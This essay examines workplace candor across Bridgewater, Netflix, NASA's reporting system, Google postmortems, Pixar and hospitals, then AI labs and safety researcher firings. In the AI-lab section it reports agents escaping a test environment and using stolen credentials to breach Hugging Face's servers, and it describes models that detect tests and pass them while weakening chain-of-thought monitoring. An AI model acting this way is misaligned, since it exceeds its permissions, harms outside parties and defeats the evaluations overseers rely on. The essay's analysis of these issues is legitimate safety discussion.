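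In 2020, after losses early in the pandemic, senior managers set up an investment committee and Dalio lost his say over the portfolio. The firm then let more of its senior people see the entire investment model, which made it easier for them to notice what was missing. This may have improved returns more than years of dot ratings did. It's strange that a company famous for radical transparency had kept the model from some of its own senior staff, even if the fear of leaks explains it.

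Luck makes it hard to tell from a fund's returns whether a management rule works. Suppose a fund's yearly return typically lands about 15 percentage points above or below its long-run average, which is plausible for one that lost 7.6% in 2023 and gained 34% in 2025. Over 12 years, the margin of error on its average return is about 8.5 points either way, so a record of 3.5% a year is compatible with a true average of 10%. If a management rule added two points a year, an observer would need more than 200 years of returns to be reasonably sure of it.

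Comparing Bridgewater with similar funds removes some of this noise, but the result depends on which funds count as similar. Institutional Investor's *Macro’s Old Guard Is Running in Place* reports that several well-known macro funds run on human judgment were flat or down for 2026 through October, so Pure Alpha's 18.4% return through September looks strong beside them. But funds that trade by rules had a far better year, with near-record returns in September, according to Institutional Investor's *Systematic Hedge Funds Deliver Near-Record Returns in September*. Culture also can't explain the differences among Bridgewater's own funds, which returned between 11% and 37% in 2025 even though the people running them all worked under the same workplace rules.

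The recovery is also hard to interpret, because the new management changed so much at once. It cut about 100 jobs, hired traders from outside, tied senior investors' pay more closely to returns and gave each chief investment officer responsibility for a separate area. It also raised the share of employees who own part of the firm from 1% to more than 60%. Crediting the recovery to the end of the baseball cards would require ruling out the effects of these other changes. Bridgewater could have learned much more about the Dot Collector's effect by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its research teams and comparing the accuracy of the two groups' forecasts, but it doesn't appear to have tried this.

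Netflix's success is even weaker evidence. Its culture was much the same in 2011, when its share price fell by 75%, as in the years when it grew to about 270 million subscribers. It also moved into streaming early, which might have made it rich under many styles of management. Its wealth, in turn, pays for parts of the culture, such as top salaries and generous severance. Millions of people have looked at its culture deck, and presumably some of them copied it at companies that then failed, but people don't write books about how those companies handled feedback.

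### What Bar Dea changed

Dalio gave up control in September 2022, when he handed his voting rights to the board. He sold his last shares and left the board in 2025. Schatzker reports that Dalio's successors had begun adjusting the culture before he gave up control, and that Bar Dea found some of the negotiations over his exit "really hard".

The clearest change is that by the spring of 2024 Bar Dea had gotten rid of baseball cards, the public profiles that summed up each employee's ratings. Many executives told Bloomberg that such changes were long overdue. Colleagues can no longer look up a person's supposed weaknesses before deciding whether to listen to her. Ending the cards doesn't necessarily end the ratings, since a firm can still collect scores without displaying them in a profile.

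Bar Dea also claims to have reversed the direction of criticism. In a Financial Times interview that appears in Today in the Markets' *Bridgewater’s chief says he has ‘rewired’ world’s largest hedge fund* (2024), he said that feedback flowed "almost entirely" from the top down when he joined in 2015, and that most of it now goes from junior employees to people above them.

Dalio had publicly described Bridgewater as a firm where a 24-year-old could give the founder a 3, and Bar Dea was there at the time. If Bar Dea is right, Jen's rating was an exception, and the firm showed one of the main signs of performed candor while advertising the opposite. He had a reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to set himself apart from Dalio, and he gave no figures for either period. The firm's archive of dots, each with the rater's name on it, could probably settle the question for the years before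 he took over.

### The rewritten statement

Bridgewater's leaders also rewrote the firm's description of its idea meritocracy. They said they wanted to reaffirm some of Dalio's concepts, add new ones and move away from "ways of being" that they thought didn't help. They didn't say which ones, so a reader has to compare the new description with Dalio's.

Bridgewater kept most of Dalio's philosophy. It still tells employees to trust in radical truth and radical transparency, and it repeats the rule that nobody has the right to hold a critical opinion without speaking up. But its new statement omits the line that followed the rule in Dalio's version, "Speak up, own it, or get out," which threatened employees with dismissal for staying silent.

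The instructions on how to criticize are gentler. Employees should voice a thought to find out whether it is right, and they should ask more and assert less when they are less sure. This is cleverer in one respect, because it lets an analyst raise a doubt that she can't yet defend. Under a system that scored her on every remark, asking "Why did we leave out last year's data?" would have been safer than saying "This forecast is wrong", and it might have helped the meeting find the same mistake.

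The largest addition concerns power. Dalio's rules required everyone to speak up, though doing so is far riskier for a junior employee than for a founder. The new statement treats criticism from the less powerful as the most important kind. It also requires leaders to invite honesty, check whether people at every level are being honest and, if they aren't, find out why. A manager whose team never objects can no longer assume that the team agrees with him.

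The statement's weakness is that it doesn't explain how to check whether employees feel free to criticize their managers. An employee who is afraid to criticize her boss will also be afraid to admit it to him, so a manager who asks his own team will mostly hear good news. Someone outside the team would have to ask, or the answers would have to be anonymous. The statement provides for neither, and it sets no penalty for a manager who punishes a critic.

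It leaves even more to judgment on transparency. Leaders should assume that more openness is better and keep increasing it until they believe they are about to do damage, which leaves the decision to the person with something to hide. One useful safeguard is that people must be open about what they are keeping back. A manager who withholds the reasons for a dismissal should at least tell his staff he is doing so, so that they can ask whether he ought to.

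The firm also proposes to judge the whole system by its outcomes, using results such as investment performance as the "objective check" on how well people work together. By that test, the culture was failing in December 2023 and highly successful two years later, though it can't have changed nearly as much as the returns did. The firm partly allows for this, writing that some outcomes take years to judge and that the quality of the process is the best guide to those. That is a better standard, but to apply it the firm must again ask whether people really speak up.

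### Recordings and dots today

It is unclear which of the old tools Bridgewater still uses. The dots were still in use after Dalio stepped down as chief executive. Mark Bertolini, then co-chief executive, told The Profile, "You get scored every time you open your mouth." In June 2024 Fortune could not confirm whether the dots were still in use, and the firm didn't immediately reply to its questions.

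The evidence on recording is better. A careers page online in October 2024, well into Bar Dea's tenure, told applicants that at Bridgewater "meetings are recorded and shared" and that the firm aimed for believability-weighted decisions. By May 2026, Bridgewater's *FAQs* for applicants described open debate, transparency and feedback but didn't mention recordings, dots or believability. The firm's culture page didn't mention them in December 2026 either.

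Neither the old claim nor the lack of a newer one proves much, because companies don't always keep such pages up to date. The culture page still lists Dalio as co-chief investment officer, a post he gave up in 2022, and still links to his 2017 talk about the "tools" behind the culture. The firm was probably still recording meetings in 2024 and may be doing so now. It is unclear whether anyone still gives dots. Copeland said in early 2024 that Bridgewater had dropped much of its management technology, which suggests that they don't, but he didn't say exactly what had been dropped. If the firm has ended the dots, it did so with little publicity, even though it still advertises radical transparency.

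### Two dismissed critics

Two former executives soon accused the new management of punishing criticism. Paul Ross, who had spent nearly two decades at the firm, and Jeff Gardner, who had spent nearly three, were among the roughly 100 people who lost their jobs in March 2023. In February 2024 they asked a court to make the firm hand over information for a possible lawsuit. According to Financial Advisor, they alleged that they had told senior managers the firm wasn't doing enough about its poor performance, that this drew a "strong negative reaction", and that the firm dismissed them partly in retaliation. Gardner had also complained repeatedly about high transaction fees and questioned whether the firm had disclosed them fairly to clients. Both men also alleged favoritism in promotions and discrimination by age and sex.

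If the account is true, the failure was serious. Poor returns were the firm's most important problem, and two of its most experienced people were doing what its rules required.

Bridgewater replied that the two were using the court and the press to seek a "large payout". It said it had given Ross three reasons for his dismissal, including that he lacked experience as an investor and that it couldn't justify his multimillion-dollar pay while making cuts. It said Gardner had turned down several other positions, insisted on leaving and demanded an extremely large severance payment. An outside law firm had investigated Ross's complaint and found it had no merit.

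That investigation deserves some weight, but Bridgewater hired the investigators, and they didn't examine Gardner's complaint. Burton describes Ross's complaint as being about favoritism and discrimination, so the lawyers may not have examined whether the firm had punished him for criticizing its performance. Ross said the firm refused to show him the report. The firm may have had good reasons, such as protecting witnesses, but the refusal fits poorly with a promise that everyone has the right to understand what makes sense.

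Both explanations could be partly true. A company that has to cut costs will consider dismissing expensive veterans, and a manager choosing among them may find it easier to dismiss those who have complained. To separate the two motives, an outsider would need to know how many equally expensive employees had not complained, and how many of them kept their jobs. In March 2024, Bridgewater asked to move the case to arbitration, which is usually private.

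The dispute also shows how much a critic at the firm could lose. Bridgewater required some of the people it dismissed that March to take two years of unpaid "gardening leave", during which they couldn't work for a competitor. Netflix, by comparison, was promising most dismissed employees at least four months' pay. An employee who expects to go two years without a salary if her boss turns against her needs a very strong reason to tell him that his fund is doing badly.

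### Netflix's shorter memo

Netflix has changed its wording more than its rules. The company says it revised its culture document four times between the 2009 deck and the June 2024 version, on which staff left 1,500 comments. It shortened that version and restored some ideas that it thought earlier revisions had watered down. These included the emphasis on employees' responsibility and the distinction between good and bad process, which had apparently given way to a belief that all process is bad.

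Netflix's changes to the keeper test mostly reassure employees, for example by promising to judge them on their whole record. Netflix says it stands by employees through short-term trouble because it needs people who "challenge the status quo and try new things" (Pringle, 2024, *Netflix wants managers to ask themselves whether they would rehire*).

The promise gives more protection to an employee whose project fails than to one whose objections annoy her manager. A failed project is visible, so a manager who fires its leader at once is plainly ignoring the memo. But a manager who is tired of an employee's objections can still decide that he wouldn't fight to keep her, and under the memo it is then fairer to part ways quickly.

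Netflix has also become more explicit about what employees must do after they disagree. The 2009 deck praised people who question actions that go against the company's values. The 2024 memo requires employees to disagree and then commit, and warns that they may have to work on shows, films or games they consider harmful. It suggests that Netflix is probably not the best place for people who would find that hard. An entertainment company can reasonably ask this of people who dislike a comedy special. But under the same policy, an employee who believes that a project will do real harm may object, and if she loses the argument, she must either help make it or leave.

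## Programs that shield the speaker from punishment

Most of the rules described so far penalize silence, but some organizations try instead to reduce the penalty for speaking. In the earlier example of 100 employees who each notice a boss's mistake, halving the penalty for telling him doubled the real criticism without adding any safe criticism, but 60 employees still said nothing.

### Reporting a mistake to NASA

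On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

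The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting program the following spring. But the FAA also punishes pilots, so a pilot who reported her own mistake would be confessing to the agency that could suspend her. The FAA therefore arranged for the reports to go to NASA, the space agency, which cannot suspend pilots. The resulting program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976.

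Suppose a pilot climbs above the altitude a controller gave her. She sends NASA a form describing what happened, with her name and contact details on a strip at the top. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may phone her to clear up a detail. NASA then returns the time-stamped strip to her as proof that she reported, and normally keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything that could identify her or the people she mentioned, add selected reports to a public database, and destroy the originals. If a report describes a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it. In 2023, for example, an alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

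The pilot gets two protections, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her. And if it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her certificate, provided that:

- she broke the rule inadvertently
- the case involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
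- the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years
- she sent her report within ten days

Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection. NASA passes them to the authorities with the names still attached.

The ten-day limit encourages reporting because a pilot often can't know that soon whether the FAA noticed her mistake. If there is a 2% chance that it did, and a suspension would cost her $20,000, then spending half an hour on the form saves her $400 on average. Even if she reports purely to protect herself, she has to report the actual mistake to be protected. By contrast, an employee at Bridgewater could meet the quota for its issue log with trivial complaints.

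NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports, and analysts had issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

NASA argues in its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the system's paperwork, that people report because they can go to a neutral third party instead of their employer or the regulator. But in the same filing, NASA estimates that airlines collect 107,100 of the 126,000 aviation reports it expects in a year, about 85%, on their own forms and then forward them. Some airlines run their own protected reporting programs, so protection may still matter a great deal to these pilots. A third party probably matters less than NASA suggests, at least where pilots trust their company's program.

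NASA credits the reports with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans idle conversation during critical phases of flight, but concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The number is hard to estimate because the system has been open to pilots across the country since it began, so there is no similar group without it to compare them with, and because aircraft and training improved over the same decades.

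### Blameless reviews at Google

Software engineers have borrowed this approach for reviewing failures. At Google, the people who keep the company's services running review an outage in a written account called a postmortem. Netflix uses the same word for meetings about dismissed colleagues.

Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a procedure in which teams decide in advance which failures require a review, such as any loss of data or an outage longer than a set limit. After such a failure, the team records what happened, what harm it did, what caused it and how to prevent it from happening again, in a shared document that others can comment on. Senior engineers check whether the analysis is deep enough and the proposed repairs are prioritized correctly. The team then circulates the review widely and archives it. The writers must assume that everyone meant well and acted correctly on the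 information they had.

A later chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, gives a real example. Google's software for retiring servers erased the disks in a rack but failed at a later step, so engineers ran the process again. The list of machines to erase was now empty, and because of a bug, the software treated an empty list as an instruction to erase everything. Within minutes it had wiped every machine of that type in the world. Users noticed little more than a slight delay, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

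An ordinary inquiry might have found whoever restarted the process and told them to be more careful. In Google's sample of a bad review, the writer similarly blames several engineers by name and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". In the better review, engineers asked why one operation could affect so many machines, proposed limits on it, and gave each repair an owner and a priority. Three years later a similar fault did far less damage, which Google attributes to those repairs.

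Google expects engineers to write a review after an outage and shields them from punishment when they do. This requirement encourages less candor for show than a live 360-degree review does, because the outage has already happened and colleagues know about it, so engineers can't confess to something safer instead.

Blameless reviews protect the speaker much less than NASA's program does. A review describes each action that led to the failure, so colleagues can often work out who took it, and that person is protected only if managers keep to the convention of not assigning blame. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from a company that sells software for handling outages, concedes that blamelessness is hard to practice. Google itself lists signs that the convention is failing, including engineers who are relieved to have had nothing to do with a big outage.

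Google is confident that it has fewer outages because of these reviews, but it gives no figures. The case of the erased disks illustrates well how a review can help, but it is weak evidence that blamelessness helped, because a company that blamed the engineer could also have fixed the bug.

### Pixar's Braintrust

Pixar, the animation studio, makes criticism easier through its Braintrust, a group of colleagues who criticize films in production but can't order changes. Ed Catmull, then president of Pixar and Disney Animation, said in Stanford eCorner's *Inside the Braintrust* (2014) that the group arose by accident, from a director and four colleagues who argued intensely about a film without getting personal.

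Pixar's Braintrust meets every few months, according to *Inside the Pixar Braintrust*. Catmull told the Rotman School of Management that directors, writers and story staff watch the current version of the film and criticize it. Everyone expects it to be bad at first. He said that every director gets a bit lost at some point, so a director who hears that his film isn't working has no special reason to be ashamed.

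Afterwards the director decides what to change, and he may ignore every suggestion. Smart Business' *How to build a creative organization without any authority* reports Catmull's reasoning that if the group could give orders, the meeting would become a contest and the director would have to defend his film. Everyone still knows who said what, but because the group can't give orders, the criticism threatens the director less, and he has less reason to resent the critic. Netflix similarly lets its informed captains ignore advice, though it also makes dissent a duty.

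Catmull also kept Steve Jobs, Pixar's co-founder, out of the meetings. Athenarium's *Dying stars at Silicon Valley* quotes Catmull as explaining that Jobs's "bigger-than-life presence" would make candor harder. Dalio stayed in the room and asked people to rate him. Keeping the most powerful person out of a meeting is much easier than teaching everyone else to defy him, but he then has to learn about problems some other way.

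Pixar's managers tried to set up similar groups elsewhere in the company, including among technical teams, but got fewer constructive ideas. First Round Review's *Spark Creativity with These Tips from Pixars President* reports that one lesson Catmull drew was that a Braintrust should have no authority. These attempts are the closest thing to a test of the design, but Catmull worked out his explanation afterwards, and the members of the new groups may also not have known each other as long as the original members had.

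Nearly all the evidence about the Braintrust comes from Catmull, who ran the studio and wrote a book about its methods. Pixar made many successful films, but nobody can know how the same directors would have done without the group. The group's members were also mostly established storytellers talking to a peer, so they risked much less by telling a director that his ending didn't work than his assistant would have.

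### Why better hospital units reported more errors

Three years before her paper on psychological safety, Edmondson published a study of drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes the study. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Staff separately answered a survey about their managers and colleagues.

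The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit, and they found more in the better-led units. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its staff's rating of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings matched exactly.

Either good managers made nurses careless, or their nurses hid fewer errors. To find out, a second researcher observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes, without having seen the survey or the error data. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad," according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). In the more open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff.

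The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors they also found in the charts. With eight units this difference could easily be luck, but it also supports the second explanation, because we would expect it if good managers mainly affected what nurses were willing to report.

A count of reports therefore mixes two things. If a unit makes *E* errors and reports a share *r* of them, the hospital sees

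$$R = E \times r$$

Suppose the nurses in one hospital unit fear punishment, make 30 errors and report 10% of them, while the nurses in a more open unit make 15 and report 80%. The hospital receives 3 error reports from the first unit and 12 from the second. A director who punished the unit with more reports would punish the safer one, and its nurses would soon report fewer errors.

Edmondson could not show that open units made fewer errors, because she had no way to count undetected ones. A 2026 review, *The Association Between Nurses’ Perceptions of Teamwork and Nurse and Patient Outcomes*, cites studies from South Korea and Iran in which good teamwork was associated with more reporting and fewer harmful events. These findings fit her explanation, but they are also correlations.

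Aviation organizations have the same trouble interpreting their report totals. The Swiss regulator FOCA processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025 and attributes the rise since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes a fall in reports as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working, though the foundation plans to check for "Reporting Fatigue". Both interpretations may be right, but if a rise and a fall can each be good news, the total alone is weak evidence of whether safety is improving.

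An independent count of what went wrong would help. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, inspectors from the US health department checked whether hospitals had recorded cases of harm that the inspectors had already identified among Medicare patients. According to TechTarget, hospitals missed 49% of these cases, compared with 86% in a 2012 report. If the amount of harm had stayed the same, this improvement would have increased recorded harm more than 3.5-fold.

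### False accusations, carelessness and comfort

NASA's procedure largely prevents people from using anonymous reports to make false accusations, because analysts delete the name of anyone the reporter mentions and the FAA can't punish people on the basis of her report. If she accuses her captain of a crime, NASA passes on the accusation with her name attached. But the same procedure keeps a truthful report from getting a dangerous captain disciplined, so it works well for reporting confusing charts but not abusive bosses. Someone with a complaint like Christopher Tarui's would need a channel in which investigators kept the names and could act on them.

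Critics also worry that immunity excuses carelessness. The FAA's waiver does excuse some, because a careless slip can be inadvertent, but it doesn't cover deliberate violations. The agency can also record a violation even when it waives the penalty, so a pilot it catches twice within five years can't use the waiver the second time. Even without a penalty, pilots have a strong reason to be careful because their own safety is at risk.

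Office workers don't have that reason, so a company that copies the waiver should make clear what it will still punish. When Minneapolis Children's Hospitals introduced blame-free reporting, it told staff that it would still punish reckless behavior, alcohol use and knowingly working far beyond their competence.

Google went further and rewarded an engineer whose software release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He received two small bonuses from colleagues and applause from an audience of thousands. He had tested the release thoroughly, and his colleagues were rewarding him for reversing it at once, not for causing the outage.

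The worry that comfort will replace rigor is harder to answer. In Edmondson's study, units whose managers scored well on setting direction also had more detected errors (the same correlation of 0.74), so the open units weren't merely friendly. But Google's advice on tone can remove useful information along with the blame. Its example of finger-pointing is an engineer who complains that a system has broken every week for three quarters and threatens to rewrite it himself. Google's recommended version leaves out how often the system breaks, which was the best argument for replacing it.

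Assuming that everyone acted sensibly also works badly when a manager has ignored a warning. Google suggests asking what warning signs there were and why people dismissed them. Those are good questions after the first failure, but if the same manager keeps ignoring warnings, someone eventually has to name that manager.

### Reports that nobody acts on

Protecting people who speak doesn't ensure that anyone acts on what they say. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there but did not take timely action. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA also did not act on concerns and recommendations from local air traffic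 staff and helicopter operators.

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board chairwoman's testimony to Congress, reports 348 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which a helicopter on one of two routes and an airplane came within 500 feet of each other (Homendy, 2026). This count comes from FAA traffic data, not from reports to NASA, so the accident doesn't show that confidential reporting failed. In 1974 the warning never reached the pilots who needed it, but in 2025 the FAA already had it. Confidential reporting can't solve that problem, because NASA can send the FAA an alert but can't make it act.

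A protected channel can also go unused. The NTSB found that the Army had taken only a limited part in safety reporting systems, although NASA accepts reports from anyone. The board's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommended that the Army survey its helicopter pilots to find out what was stopping them.

Too many warnings can be as bad as too few. Controllers at the airport often heard an automatic alarm for possible collisions, which sounded during 18 of their transmissions in the half hour before the accident. Research that Homendy cites estimates that 81% to 87% of such alarms are a nuisance and suggests that this may teach controllers to respond poorly to the critical ones. People who received every pilot's report unsorted might learn to ignore the reports too. NASA pays about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report,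 for staff to process them.

Hospital staff left many events unrecorded because they didn't regard them as harm or because recording them wasn't standard practice. A promise of immunity wouldn't change that, since it only addresses fear of punishment. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and even fewer led to improvements. Google warns that repairs can similarly go unfinished when companies reward engineers for writing reviews but not for completing the repairs. Twice a year it sets aside a week for closing old items and gives small prizes to the engineers who close the most.

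Acting on reports may also bring in more of them. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, summarizes a study of hospital surveys in which organizational learning and feedback about errors were most closely linked to frequent reporting. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because a nurse who sees her last report lead to a repair has more reason to write another.

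## Speaking freely inside AI research organizations today

In an AI laboratory, the most valuable criticism is usually bad news about a model the company wants to release. A researcher may have found that a safety method has stopped working or that a test the model passed is flawed, or may have concluded that the company should hold the model back.

One way to supervise a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. This check has become less reliable for OpenAI's recent Astra models. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company until October 2026, worked on finding out why, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter he wrote with Wang and Balesni. The three think companies shouldn't go ahead with developments that make models even harder to monitor, so a negative result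 like this one could count against an entire product plan.

A flaw in a test is easier to overlook. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only during tests will pass. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that managers believe their test catches 90% of the dangerous ones. They should then conclude that a model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 20% of dangerous models because they can detect it, the chance is 8.2%. A researcher who knows this and keeps quiet leaves her managers underestimating the risk more than sevenfold.

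Someone who objects to a release is asking colleagues to delay something they may have worked on for months. If they overrule her and nothing goes wrong, they still can't tell whether she was mistaken or they were lucky.

### What Anthropic's chief executive tells his staff

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture. Every two weeks he talks to the staff for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. He takes questions, and during the week he posts answers and thoughts on a Slack channel. He says he wants a reputation for telling the company the truth and avoiding "corpo speak", the defensive language that companies often need in public. In *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei spends up to 40% of his time*, Quiroz-Gutierrez likens this to Dalio's radical transparency.

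The likeness is only partial, because Amodei describes a boss who is frank with his employees, whereas Bridgewater's rules also required employees to be frank with their boss. Amodei mentions no rule requiring Anthropic employees to ask questions at the talks.

Some independent evidence suggests that Amodei does speak plainly to staff. In July 2025 *Wired* published a leaked Slack message in which he told them that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Amodei says he can be unfiltered because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts, but someone who read this message passed it to a reporter.

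That trust is harder to maintain in a fast-growing company. Anthropic grew from 2,300 employees at the end of 2025 (Fore, 2026, *Dario Amodei only has 1 direct report, his chief of staff*) to 3,500 by October 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*), so at least a third of Amodei's audience had joined within about ten months.

Dario Amodei manages only his chief of staff directly. The other senior leaders report to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, so executives who disagree with him aren't contradicting their own manager. Daniela is his sister and co-founder, though, which may cancel out much of the benefit.

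Public accounts from Anthropic's employees are scarce and don't settle whether people can challenge its leadership. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. 10News reports that he suggested in a public letter that it had been hard to make sure the organization's principles guided its actions. This is a complaint about what Anthropic did, and he may have been free to make it at every staff meeting. Evidence of how often a junior employee's objection had changed a decision would be more useful.

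Earlier in 2026 Anthropic also dropped a pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures, citing competition and a lack of regulation. An employee who doubted the safeguards could previously point to the pledge, but now she has to persuade colleagues who can answer that a competitor will go ahead anyway.

The laboratories also have written protections. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said that no non-disparagement clause would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in July 2025 that only OpenAI, among the companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy.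 After October 2026, however, OpenAI's staff had reason to wonder how the company would apply its own rules.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents had used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

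About a month later OpenAI fired both men and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. It cited a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying it found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI didn't disclose the specific violations. It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the firings to METR or Hugging Face (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

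The three dispute this:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
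- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and top executives, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The main disagreement is about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues describe an unprecedented investigation during which the company was still working out its policies. These descriptions could both be accurate, since a company can have a clear rule against sharing secrets but no settled practice for deciding what an outside investigator needs to know.

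If Wang's account is right, her case is the most damaging to candor. She reported her own mistake almost immediately, which is what NASA's program and Google's blameless reviews try to encourage. A colleague who later opened the wrong email would have had good reason not to report it. But OpenAI may have had other evidence against her that she didn't mention or didn't know about.

The letter argues that the firings have made the remaining staff afraid to speak. Its writers weren't neutral, since they had just lost their jobs, and an outsider can't easily measure fear inside a company. But their argument doesn't depend on their innocence, because colleagues who can't see the evidence know only that three safety employees, two of whom had worked closely with outsiders, were suddenly gone. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out. OpenAI may have kept the details private to protect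 the people involved or because it expected a lawsuit. Netflix's emails about dismissed colleagues could be cruel, but they gave the remaining staff some idea of what to avoid.

The same letter contains evidence in OpenAI's favor. The three wrote that until the firings they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. They also wrote that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. That many people probably wouldn't have signed if they had expected to be fired for it, although signing with hundreds of others is much safer than objecting alone.

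OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in February. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The timing alone doesn't show that she was fired for opposing the plan.

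David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an October 3 essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies needed the rigor of nuclear plants and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures" and reports his view that these failures grow as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

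Netflix's culture deck argued for having few rules but made an exception for nuclear power, and Robinson in effect wants the same exception for AI. His criticism would stand even if everyone at OpenAI felt free to speak, because warnings do little good if the next launch comes before anyone has time to act on them.

Employees also need to know who is responsible for hearing their warnings. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had shut its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team, but it is undisputed that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biological and cyber risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. This could put the assessors closer to the work they assess, but it could also leave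 some of them objecting to their own team's plans.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

OpenAI's employees had worried about retaliation before. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that the company had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred signers from revealing that it existed.

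Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. According to VentureBeat, he considered it unethical, and he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Like Bridgewater's exit contracts, the agreement restricted criticism as well as the disclosure of trade secrets. After the story came out, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce the agreements, and it released former employees from the promise not to criticize the company. Anthropic later acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them.

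In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind, one of whom was still there. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization
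- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed

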